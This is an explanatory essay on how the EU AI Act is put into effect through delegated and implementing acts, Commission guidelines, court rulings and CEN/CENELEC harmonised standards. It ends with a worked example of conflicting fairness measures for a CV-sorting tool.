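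A delay by the Commission carries different risks for the two tasks. A medical device maker must meet the AI Act's duties in full if there is no Article 2(13) act, while a maker of industrial robots would have only the general safety rules for machines to follow if there is no machinery act. The legislature wrote in the preamble that the deadline is meant "to avoid a legal gap", but the amendment contains no fallback if the Commission misses it.

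The list of provisions that the machinery acts must reflect also leaves out Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning trained people to oversee them. A factory owner would have to rely on workplace safety law for such duties. Machinery still gets firmer guarantees than aviation, because the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components for aircraft.

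### What only the legislature can change

The Commission can adopt delegated acts only under the 14 provisions listed in Article 97. None of these lets it change the Act's definitions, penalties, start dates or the headings of the eight areas in Annex III. The EU therefore needed a full legislative amendment in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. The same limit applies to new high-risk areas. For example, the eight areas don't obviously cover chatbots that lonely people use for company. If such chatbots turned out to be harmful, the Commission could propose a new area but could not create one itself.

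The most important provision the Commission cannot change by delegated act is the list of banned practices in Article 5. It must review both this list and Annex III every year, but of the two it can amend only Annex III on its own. When AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images became widespread, the ban on them had to go through Parliament and the Council. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* lists the ban among Parliament's amendments to the Digital Omnibus. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the duty to mark AI-generated content is €15 million or 3%.

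The legislature had to make many choices in writing the ban. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish images. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. In the preamble, the legislature accepted that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explained why it considered the interference justified.

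The ban is a partial counterexample to the usual argument for delegation, which is that it is faster than legislation. The Council settled its negotiating position on the Omnibus on 13 March 2026, and the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, less than four months later. The objection period alone can last six months for a delegated act. But the ban was added to a bill that was already in progress and had a hard deadline. Without such a bill, Parliament and the Council would have had to wait for a Commission proposal and negotiate from the beginning.

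### How the Court draws the line

Article 97 sets the outer limit of the Commission's powers, but a power that the legislature has granted can still be unlawful. The legislature may not delegate a law's essential elements, and the EU's Court of Justice decides what counts as essential. (In EU product law, "essential requirements" means the basic safety requirements for a product. The legislature can describe the AI rules for machinery as essential in this sense and still delegate them as non-essential elements of the law.)

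The leading case is C-355/10, *Parliament v Council*, from 2012. The Council had used a delegated power to set rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. Among other things, the rules let border guards stop and seize ships and take the people on board to another country. Most members of Parliament who voted opposed the rules, but they fell short of the absolute majority needed to veto them, so Parliament went to court. The Court rejected the Council's argument that Parliament could not sue over a measure it had failed to veto, and annulled the rules for two reasons. The rules required weighing conflicting interests, which is a political choice for the legislature, and they allowed such serious interference with fundamental rights that the legislature had to be involved. The rules stayed in force until the legislature replaced them.

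The judgment concerned the system of delegation before the Treaty of Lisbon, but the Court has since applied the same test to delegated acts. The test is meant to be objective, so the legislature can't make an element non-essential by calling it that. The Court also takes the field into account, so what is essential in border control may not be essential in product safety.

The Court is far less strict about which kind of act the legislature chooses. In C-427/12 (2014), the Commission objected to having to set fees for the approval of biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, by implementing act instead of delegated act. The Court held that the legislature has discretion over this choice and that judges should step in only for a manifest error. In C-88/14 (2015), the Commission objected to a law that required a delegated act to suspend visa-free travel for citizens of a country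 that demanded visas from EU citizens. It lost again because the suspension changed a list in the law's annex, and amending a law is a task for delegated acts. The Court added that the right instrument does not depend on how much discretion the Commission has. A challenge arguing that the AI Act should have used delegated acts for, say, sandboxes would therefore have little chance.

In C-286/14, a 2016 case on EU infrastructure funding, the Court distinguished the power to *amend* a law from the power to *supplement* it. When the Commission may only supplement a law, it has to write a separate act and respect everything the legislature has already laid down. Article 2(13) of the AI Act is a power to supplement, although the 2026 preamble also describes it as amending the Act. The Commission can therefore specify where Article 2(13) limits a duty, but it can't use that power to reword the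 duty.

Dyson challenged a delegated act on energy labels for vacuum cleaners, under which manufacturers tested their machines with an empty dust container. The EU's General Court annulled the act in 2018, after the Court of Justice had sent the case back in 2017. The parent law required labels to inform buyers about energy consumption during use, which the judges treated as an essential element, and a test with an empty container doesn't reflect normal use. A choice that looks purely technical can therefore exceed the Commission's delegated powers. Something similar could happen under the AI Act if the Commission accepted a product law as equivalent based on a comparison that missed the harms the AI Act is meant to prevent.

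### Is the high-risk list an essential element?

The power in Article 7 is the most open to challenge on this ground. The list of high-risk uses determines who has the Act's main duties, and Ebers describes a lively debate about it during the negotiations. Adding a use imposes new costs on companies and exposes them to fines. Removing one withdraws safeguards from people who may have no choice about facing the system, such as asylum seekers or suspects in a police investigation. In either case, the Commission has to weigh business freedom and public benefit against fundamental rights, which resembles the weighing that the Court reserved for the legislature in the Frontex case.

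The defence of Article 7 is that the legislature has already weighed the competing interests. It chose the eight areas, tied the required level of risk to its own list and laid down eleven criteria. The Commission only applies these choices to products that did not exist, or that nobody had noticed, when the legislature voted. The visa case gives the Commission a little support, because the Court accepted a delegated power over an annex even though its use could affect the citizens of a whole country. But the dispute was about the type of act, not about whether the list was essential. A better argument is that the Frontex rules authorised guards to use force against people, while a change to Annex III authorises nobody to do anything. A system removed from the list is also still subject to data protection and anti-discrimination law.

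The areas and the conditions are probably essential, and the individual entries are not. The Commission could then safely add tenant scoring if it could show that tenant scoring belongs to an existing area. Removing every use in law enforcement would not be safe, because it would in effect delete an area that the legislature chose. Such an act would probably also fail the conditions in Article 7(3), so a court might never need to decide the constitutional question.

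The same reasoning applies to the compute threshold. The legislature told the Commission to keep it in line with the state of the art, so raising it to 10^26 would look like a routine update if the evidence supports the change. A threshold so high that no model met it would be much harder to defend, because it would largely disable the presumption that the legislature wrote into the Act.

Parliament, the Council or any member state could bring such a case directly, within two months of the act's publication. A company can do so only in narrower circumstances, but it can also dispute the act's validity before a national court. That court would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice before treating the act as invalid. The vendor of the tenant-scoring tool would probably find out whether the act is valid through a national court, after a regulator had already told it to comply.

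## What do implementing acts and guidelines settle, and who can block them?

Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act, but they can't veto an implementing act or guidelines. A committee of member-state officials can stop most implementing acts if enough of its members object. Nobody outside the Commission can stop guidelines. So far the Commission has used implementing acts mostly for procedure, such as how it investigates the provider of an AI model. It has used guidelines to answer a question that matters more to most companies, which is whether the AI Act covers them.

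### How the committee votes

Article 98 of the AI Act sets up a committee to assist the Commission and applies the "examination procedure" from Regulation 182/2011, the EU's general law on implementing acts. Each member state sends a representative, and a Commission official chairs the meetings but does not vote. The committee uses the Council's normal qualified majority of at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

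| Committee's vote | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | It must adopt the act |
| Qualified majority against | It can't adopt the draft as it stands |
| No qualified majority either way, 14 or more states against | It can't adopt the draft as it stands |
| No qualified majority either way, fewer than 14 states against | It may adopt the act, except on a few subjects such as human health and safety |

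If the vote blocks a draft, the Commission can submit an amended version to the committee within two months or take the draft to an appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also consists of member-state representatives, usually more senior ones, and uses the same majorities. At that stage, only a qualified majority against the draft prevents the Commission from adopting it.

The states can therefore stop a determined Commission only if at least 15 of them, with at least 65% of the EU population, vote against its draft. Germany, France, Italy and any fourth country could prevent that by abstaining, because the other 23 states have less than 65% of the population. In 2023, for example, the states reached no qualified majority for or against renewing the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, either in the committee or on appeal, and the Commission renewed it for ten years.

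The AI acts have passed more easily. According to their preambles, the two that the Commission adopted in 2026 follow the opinion of the "Artificial Intelligence Committee", which means a qualified majority of states supported them. The states may still have had objections, since the Commission can change a draft before the vote to win support.

This committee is easy to confuse with the AI Board. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Board as the only body through which the Commission engages member states on implementing acts. But according to the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a sub-group of the Board helps the Commission prepare the rules on regulatory sandboxes, and the draft then goes to the committee.

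Parliament has no vote at any stage. Under Article 11 of Regulation 182/2011, it can tell the Commission that a draft goes beyond the powers granted in the parent law, and the Council can do the same. The Commission must then review the draft and say whether it will keep, change or withdraw it, but it may keep the draft unchanged. Parliament can't use this right to object to the policy of a draft that stays within those powers.

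Parliament can still go to court afterwards, as it did over rules for EURES, the EU's network of public employment services, in a case it lost in 2014 (C-65/13). The Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail if it serves the general aims of the parent law and is necessary or appropriate to carry it out. It may not amend or supplement the law, even in its non-essential elements.

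### Ten powers, three adopted acts

These are the ten implementing powers left after the 2026 amendment:

| Subject | Article | State in early December 2026 | Who has to follow the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 68 | Adopted March 2025 | The Commission and the panel's experts |
| Evaluating general-purpose models | 92 | Adopted July 2026 | The Commission, its experts and the providers |
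| Fining model providers | 101 | Adopted July 2026, in the same act | The Commission and the providers |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 58 | Adopted November 2026 | National authorities and participating companies |
| AI Office proceedings on AI systems | 75d | Draft | The AI Office and the companies it investigates |
| Plans for real-world testing | 60 | No final text | Companies that test high-risk systems outside a sandbox |
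| Common specifications | 41 | Optional, unused | Nobody, but departures need a justification |
| Common rules on labelling AI content | 50 | Optional, if a code is inadequate | Companies with labelling duties |
| Common rules for general-purpose models | 56 | Optional, if a code is missing or inadequate | Model providers |
| Withdrawing a testing body's status | 37 | Optional, if a member state fails to act | The testing body |

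The Commission largely chose the order in which it adopted implementing acts. According to a Lexis+ summary, it can decide when to adopt them where the law sets no date. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists its priorities for 2026 as procedure for general-purpose models, sandboxes and the AI Office's supervision of AI systems. By December the Commission had adopted acts on the first two and drafted one on the third.

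The oldest act, from March 2025, sets up the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. These organisational rules can still affect companies. An alert from the panel can lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without the open call it normally has to hold.

### How the Commission investigates a model provider

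The implementing act on model providers shows how much can depend on procedure. Article 92(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what this access can include. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), access to the servers that run it and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' actions if the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation depends on that.

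Providers get some protection in return:

- They can challenge the independence of an outside expert. The Commission must look at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.
- They have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
- Their outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. Their own staff can't.
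- The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The draft implementing regulation gave providers at least 14 days to answer (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, 2026), and the adopted version gives them a week longer. The Commission consulted the public on the draft from 12 March to 9 April (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation*, 2026). Either the comments or the committee could account for the change.

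PPC Land also describes the regulation as procedural, creating no new substantive duties. That is mostly right, but the provision on interim measures is harder to describe that way. In urgent cases, the Commission can order such measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, based on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't mention interim orders. A provider could argue that the Commission has supplemented the Act, which the EURES judgment forbids. The Commission could answer that it has only set out how to use an existing power urgently. Both arguments seem reasonable, and a court may have to choose between them the first time the Commission makes such an order.

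The act took effect on 10 August 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records, eight days after the Commission's power to fine model providers began. The Commission may soon need to use the act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of Parliament and a number of researchers urge the Commission to follow up, if necessary with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

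### Rules for sandboxes

The Commission adopted its rules for regulatory sandboxes on 10 November 2026, 11 months after the consultation opened on 2 December 2025. The amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58* page requires the examination procedure for these rules. The adoption date leaves national authorities less than nine months to open their sandboxes.

Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the regulation's preamble. Small companies take part for free unless there are exceptional costs, and authorities may charge others no more than the actual cost. Authorities in every country are to use common selection criteria, and applicants can appeal a refusal. For example, the maker of the CV-sorting software could apply if it was unsure how the accuracy requirement applied to its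 product.

Leaving a sandbox gives a company no presumption of conformity and doesn't count as approval to sell its product. But authorities should view the exit report favourably and use it to speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent". The legislature seems to have wanted sandboxes to help companies understand the law without becoming a second route to certification.

The common criteria partly address the European Parliamentary Research Service's warning that companies might shop around for the least strict sandbox. They don't resolve its other concern, that some authorities would have far more money and staff than others. The preamble lets authorities consider their own capacity when they choose participants, so a company's chances may still depend on where it applies.

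### A draft that may not need a vote

The 2026 amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of certain AI systems. These include systems that form part of the largest online platforms, and most systems that the developer of a general-purpose model, or another firm in its group, builds on that model, such as a chatbot. The Commission has drafted an implementing act on how the AI Office will run proceedings about these systems.

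The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, commented on 19 November. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), it broadly supports the rules on access to the file and on limitation periods. It asks for equal treatment on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. That protection matters because an investigation may depend on what employees or business customers are willing to disclose.

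The legal basis, Article 75d(3) as enacted in July, says that the Commission "may" adopt rules on access to the file. But Article 75c(8) says that the same act "shall" specify the limitation periods, so the Commission probably has to adopt it. More importantly, Article 75d(3) doesn't mention the examination procedure, although the articles on sandboxes and on labelling rules do. Read literally, it lets the Commission adopt the act without a committee vote. The Commission may well consult the committee anyway, and the omission may be an oversight, but a company that lost a case could raise the point in court.

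### Guidelines and their timing

Article 96 of the Act lists seven topics on which the Commission must write guidelines, and Article 6(5) adds the classification of high-risk systems. The Commission must involve the AI Board and pay particular attention to small companies, local public authorities and the sectors most affected. It doesn't need the Board's agreement, and neither the committee nor Parliament votes. The five sets that have got furthest are these:

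| Guidelines | Published | Rules they explain start | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 4 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | Two days after |
| Definition of an AI system | 6 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | Four days after |
| Providers of general-purpose models | 18 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 15 days before |
| Transparency duties | July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 13 days before |
| High-risk classification | Draft only, since May 2026 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Final text due 2 February 2026 |

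Companies had to prepare for the first four sets of rules with little or no time to read the Commission's interpretation. The amendment eased this for labelling by giving providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output.

The classification guidelines are the only ones of the five with a deadline in the Act, and they are now ten months late. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties but not that deadline. A member state or Parliament could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a deadline for criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals, though the law there required a binding act.

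Part of the delay may have been sensible, because final guidelines issued in February would already have needed a rewrite. While the Commission was consulting on its draft, the legislature changed the definition of "safety component", one of the terms that decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. Under the new text, AI used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

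The legislature can also write explanations itself. The February 2025 guidelines on banned practices predate the ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. The preamble of the amendment contains the kind of detail on that ban expected in guidelines. For example, brightening an existing intimate picture isn't covered, and reasonable safeguards may include filters and training a model to refuse. Parliament and the Council voted on that text, which they have never done for a Commission guideline.

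### How guidelines can decide who is regulated

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it sets no numerical threshold. The Commission added an indicative one in its July 2025 guidelines. A model counts if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training exceeded that figure.

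The Commission had proposed 10^22 in its consultation draft three months earlier. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^22 operations to train would have been above the threshold in April and below it in July. The change removed the presumption that such a developer had a model provider's duties, and nobody outside the Commission had to approve it.

The Commission based its figure on the preamble to the 2024 Act, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general enough. The Commission presented 10^23 as roughly the computation needed to train such a model. But models with the same number of parameters can take different amounts of computation to train, and the Commission chose which measure to use.

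Under the guidelines' indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For example, a company that adapts an open model to summarise medical records becomes a provider if the original took 6 × 10^23 operations to train and the adaptation takes more than 2 × 10^23. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

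The one-third test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from duties designed for model developers, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. A small amount of fine-tuning, far below the one-third threshold, can remove much of a model's safety training.

Novelli and colleagues suggested a risk-based test for the related question of when a change to a high-risk *system* is big enough to require a new assessment. They think ordinary fine-tuning shouldn't count, but fine-tuning with particularly biased data or removing safety layers should. They also suggest letting developers describe expected updates in advance, as makers of medical devices can, so that planned changes need no new assessment. This would suit the vendor of CV-sorting software, which probably updates its product several times a year. The Commission has not yet published its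 guidelines on which changes require a new assessment.

The Commission needs a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but it can replace the 10^23 figure by publishing new guidelines. It therefore has more freedom to change which models count as general-purpose AI than to change which of them are presumed to pose systemic risk. The difference in legal force partly justifies this, since a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 has to rebut a presumption in the law, while a provider whose model exceeds only 10^23 can argue that the Commission has misread the definition.

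### What legal force guidelines have

Guidelines don't bind companies, but three groups have to deal with them in different ways.

Article 99(1) requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account on penalties. National authorities may also publish their own guidance, "taking into account" the Commission's. A national regulator can therefore depart from the Commission's reading, but it will need a reason. Article 99(1) matters little for general-purpose models, because the Commission imposes those fines itself.

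The Court of Justice held in a 2005 competition case (C-189/02 P) that the Commission may not depart from its own guidelines in an individual case unless it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. A developer that relied on the guidelines and stayed below 10^23 would therefore have a good defence against a fine for not documenting its model.

Courts have the final say on what the Act means, but guidelines are hard to challenge in court. In a 2021 case brought by the French banking federation against guidelines from the EU's banking authority (C-911/19), the Court held that nobody could bring a direct action to annul them because they weren't binding, though a national court could ask it whether they were valid. But in 1997 France persuaded the Court to annul a Commission communication on pension funds (C-57/95) because it imposed obligations that weren't in the treaty. If the Commission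 used guidelines to add a duty to the AI Act, a member state could sue on the same ground.

### Templates

Whether a company can ignore a template depends on the article that provides for it. Model providers must follow the AI Office's template when they summarise their training data. The AI Office published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. A small company that chooses simplified technical documentation must use the Commission's form, and testing bodies must accept it.

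The template for the fundamental rights impact assessment will probably affect the most organisations. Article 27 requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess how a system could affect people's rights before first using it. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that sorts job applications with AI would have to make the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software normally wouldn't.

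The AI Office released a draft template in November 2026, prepared with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Uuk reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that the duty starts on 2 December 2027. Once the template is final, these organisations must use it and send the result to their market surveillance authority. Neither a committee nor Parliament votes on the form's questions, which will influence what harms the council looks for.

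By contrast, the template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale will no longer be binding. In 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the binding version, a change the Council of the European Union summarised as "offering more flexibility". The 2026 amendment replaced it with a voluntary template, due three months before the duties for listed uses begin. Companies can now design a plan that suits them, but they have lost the certainty of a binding format, and member states have lost their vote on it.

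### Do guidelines make law without a vote?

The main criticism of guidelines is that the Commission can use them to make rules that it couldn't get through a legislature or a committee. In a 2007 resolution, Parliament made this complaint about non-binding EU texts in general, calling them ambiguous and warning that they could upset the balance between the institutions. Critics can point to the 10^23 figure, which most developers will treat as the rule because a dispute with the Commission costs more than compliance. The Court may never have to decide whether the figure is right.

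The defence of guidelines is that they bind only the Commission. Somebody has to interpret "significant generality", and without guidelines each company would learn the Commission's view only when it was investigated. Publishing that view early lets critics challenge it and companies plan for it. If Parliament and the Council disagree with the Commission's interpretation, they can change the Act, as they did when they rewrote the definition of a safety component.

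Implementing acts are binding legislation, although the Portuguese government's *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* page wrongly describes all these instruments as tools and "not additional legislation". But whether a text is binding can be a misleading guide to its effect on companies, because most of the implementing acts so far govern how authorities act, while some of the non-binding texts determine which companies have duties.

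The defence is more convincing when someone other than the Commission enforces the rules. For the CV-sorting software, a national authority will usually check compliance and a national court will hear the dispute, so people who didn't write the guidelines will decide whether to accept the Commission's reading. For a general-purpose model, the Commission writes the guidelines, investigates the provider and sets the fine. A provider that disagrees can get an independent review only from the EU's courts, and smaller developers will rarely find that worth the cost.

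## Who writes the technical standards, and what legal force do they have?

The Commission writes its own guidelines, but it has left most of the technical detail on high-risk systems to CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and Danish Standards. Their standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the Official Journal, it carries the presumption of conformity and the Court of Justice treats it as part of EU law. By late October 2026, the Commission had cited one AI standard in the Journal.

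### From the request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission, and a committee of member states votes on that request under the examination procedure. The Commission sent its first request on AI in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matches the final text. The table matches the ten areas in the request with the drafts in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), which includes a progress list from 10 July.

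| Area | Article of the AI Act | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Draft out for comment until 30 July |
| Quality of data sets | 10 | Drafts on data quality and on bias, due out for comment in September |
| Logging | 12 | Draft out for comment until 20 August |
| Information for users | 13 | No separate draft listed |
| Human oversight | 14 | No separate draft listed |
| Accuracy | 15 | No separate draft listed |
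| Robustness | 15 | No separate draft listed |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft out for comment until 30 July |
| Quality management | 17 | Approved, awaiting publication |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | No separate draft listed |

A single standard can cover several areas, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody is working on the subject.

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) notes that JTC 21 can also adopt international standards from the global bodies ISO and IEC. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission found it unsuitable, partly because it defines risk differently. ISO standards define risk roughly as the effect of uncertainty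 on objectives, usually the organisation's own. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, so a company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still unfairly reject good applicants.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment (the enquiry) and then hold a formal vote. Since a 2022 change to EU law, only the national bodies, not companies, can vote on a requested standard. The quality management standard went through both stages, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to give six delayed drafts to a small drafting group and publish them without a formal vote if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary, and commits them to dealing with comments from the enquiry in the next version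 of each standard. A consumer group's valid objection could therefore come too late to change the version that companies rely on first.

Citation by the Commission is the last step in giving a standard legal force, and the quality management standard, EN 18286, has reached it. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 and announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited the standard on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The October date that the European Parliament's research service gives is therefore when it gained legal force.

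The presumption of conformity applies only to requirements that the standard covers, and the preamble to the European Commission's 2025 request ties it to Articles 9 to 15. Quality management is in Article 17, so there is some doubt about exactly what a company gains from the citation. The Commission seems to think the presumption can apply to Article 17, since it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible basis for one.

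### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

According to the European Parliament's research service, the May 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set when it updated the request in June. In October they adopted the shortened procedure, and in November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which led to an amendment postponing the high-risk rules. The first standard came out in the same month as the amendment, more than three years after the original request.

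In February 2025, two months before the draft standards were due, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all of them. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. This left little time to reorganise a whole set of standards that experts from many countries must agree on.

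The experts' task was also difficult because the request they worked from predated the final Act, and some of the requirements were still changing. Earlier EU product standards had mostly dealt with physical safety, but these also had to cover fundamental rights, in fields as different as schools and border control.

The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment attributes the postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking products. Even if the standards had been on time, some companies might have had no testing body to use.

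The Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules until some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Under the Commission's version, the pace of work in a private committee would have helped to decide when job applicants and patients got the Act's protection. The fixed dates remove that dependence, but companies now bear the risk that the standards will be late again. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the six late drafts in the last quarter of 2026. That looks optimistic for the standards on bias and data quality, which weren't due for public comment until September.

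The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and it refers providers of these models to the code of practice instead.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Outsiders can't easily find out whom the experts work for. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the Commission says it has no official statistics. The two counts that exist seem to contradict each other.

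Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that about 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies, and about 9% from civil society. The Commission, citing answers to a March 2025 questionnaire from JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, says that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

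Both counts could be roughly right. A questionnaire covers only the people who answer it, and the Commission gave no response rate. The result also depends on whether consultants are counted as industry. If a tenth of the members are consultants who describe themselves as independent, a 55% share for business falls to 45%, and "more than half" of the members are outside industry. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients for this reason, since a consultant who claims to be independent may advise a large AI developer.

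A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Lewis and colleagues argue that large multinational companies do most of the work in standards bodies because they can pay teams of experienced experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. They base this on earlier legal research about standard-setting, not on a count of JTC 21's participants. The Commission doesn't deny that industry has a central role, but replies that writing technical specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the result.

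EU law recognises four civil society organisations as representatives of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting, and the EU pays part of their costs. Its annual grants, which cover all their standards work and not only AI, average €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. Some of the four have real influence in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights charity 5Rights also take part.

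These groups can propose wording, argue against a draft and comment during the enquiry, but only the national bodies can vote. The groups also can't take a dispute to the public as they would over a bill in Parliament. CEN and CENELEC don't allow working documents to circulate outside the process, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who said what. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to open up the work, tells readers who want details of a draft to ask their national standards body.

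Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission answered that those rules would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a fair objection to the conflict-of-interest rules, but it doesn't justify keeping the experts' employers secret. On that point, the Commission said it didn't hold the information and that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules.

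The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). Two days later, she published a request for more openness in the drafting of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### One tool, two verdicts on fairness

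The membership of JTC 21 matters more because its work is not purely technical, as the planned standard on bias shows. Suppose the maker of the CV-sorting software tests it on 100 men and 100 women, after careful interviews have shown which of them are suitable for the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool shortlists | 50 | 15 |
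| Suitable people on the shortlist | 40 | 12 |
| Share of the shortlist that is unsuitable | 10 of 50, or 20% | 3 of 15, or 20% |
| Share of suitable people the tool rejects | 10 of 50, or 20% | 8 of 20, or 40% |

Shortlisted men and women are equally likely to be suitable, but the tool rejects suitable women at twice the rate of suitable men. A recruiter would naturally care about how reliable the shortlist is, while a suitable woman would care about her chance of being rejected.

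The company could lower the cut-off for women. If this added four suitable women and five unsuitable ones, the women's shortlist would grow to 24, and the tool would reject 20% of suitable women, the same as for men. But a third of the shortlisted women would be unsuitable, compared with a fifth of the men, so the tool would meet the measure it failed before and fail the one it met. A separate cut-off for women might also count as unlawful sex discrimination.

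A better tool could make both measures equal, but a third gap would then open up. Call the share of suitable people in a group *p*, the unsuitable share of the shortlist *u*, and the share of suitable people rejected *m*. The share of unsuitable people who get onto the shortlist, *f*, then follows from the other three:

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 − *m*)

If *u* and *m* are 20% for both groups, *f* is 20% for men and 5% for women, so an unsuitable man would be four times as likely as an unsuitable woman to get an interview. As long as the tool makes these kinds of mistakes and the groups differ in *p*, the three error rates can't all be the same for both groups.

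The same problem was behind an American dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites the news organisation ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as others. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants, and both sides could support their claims with the data.

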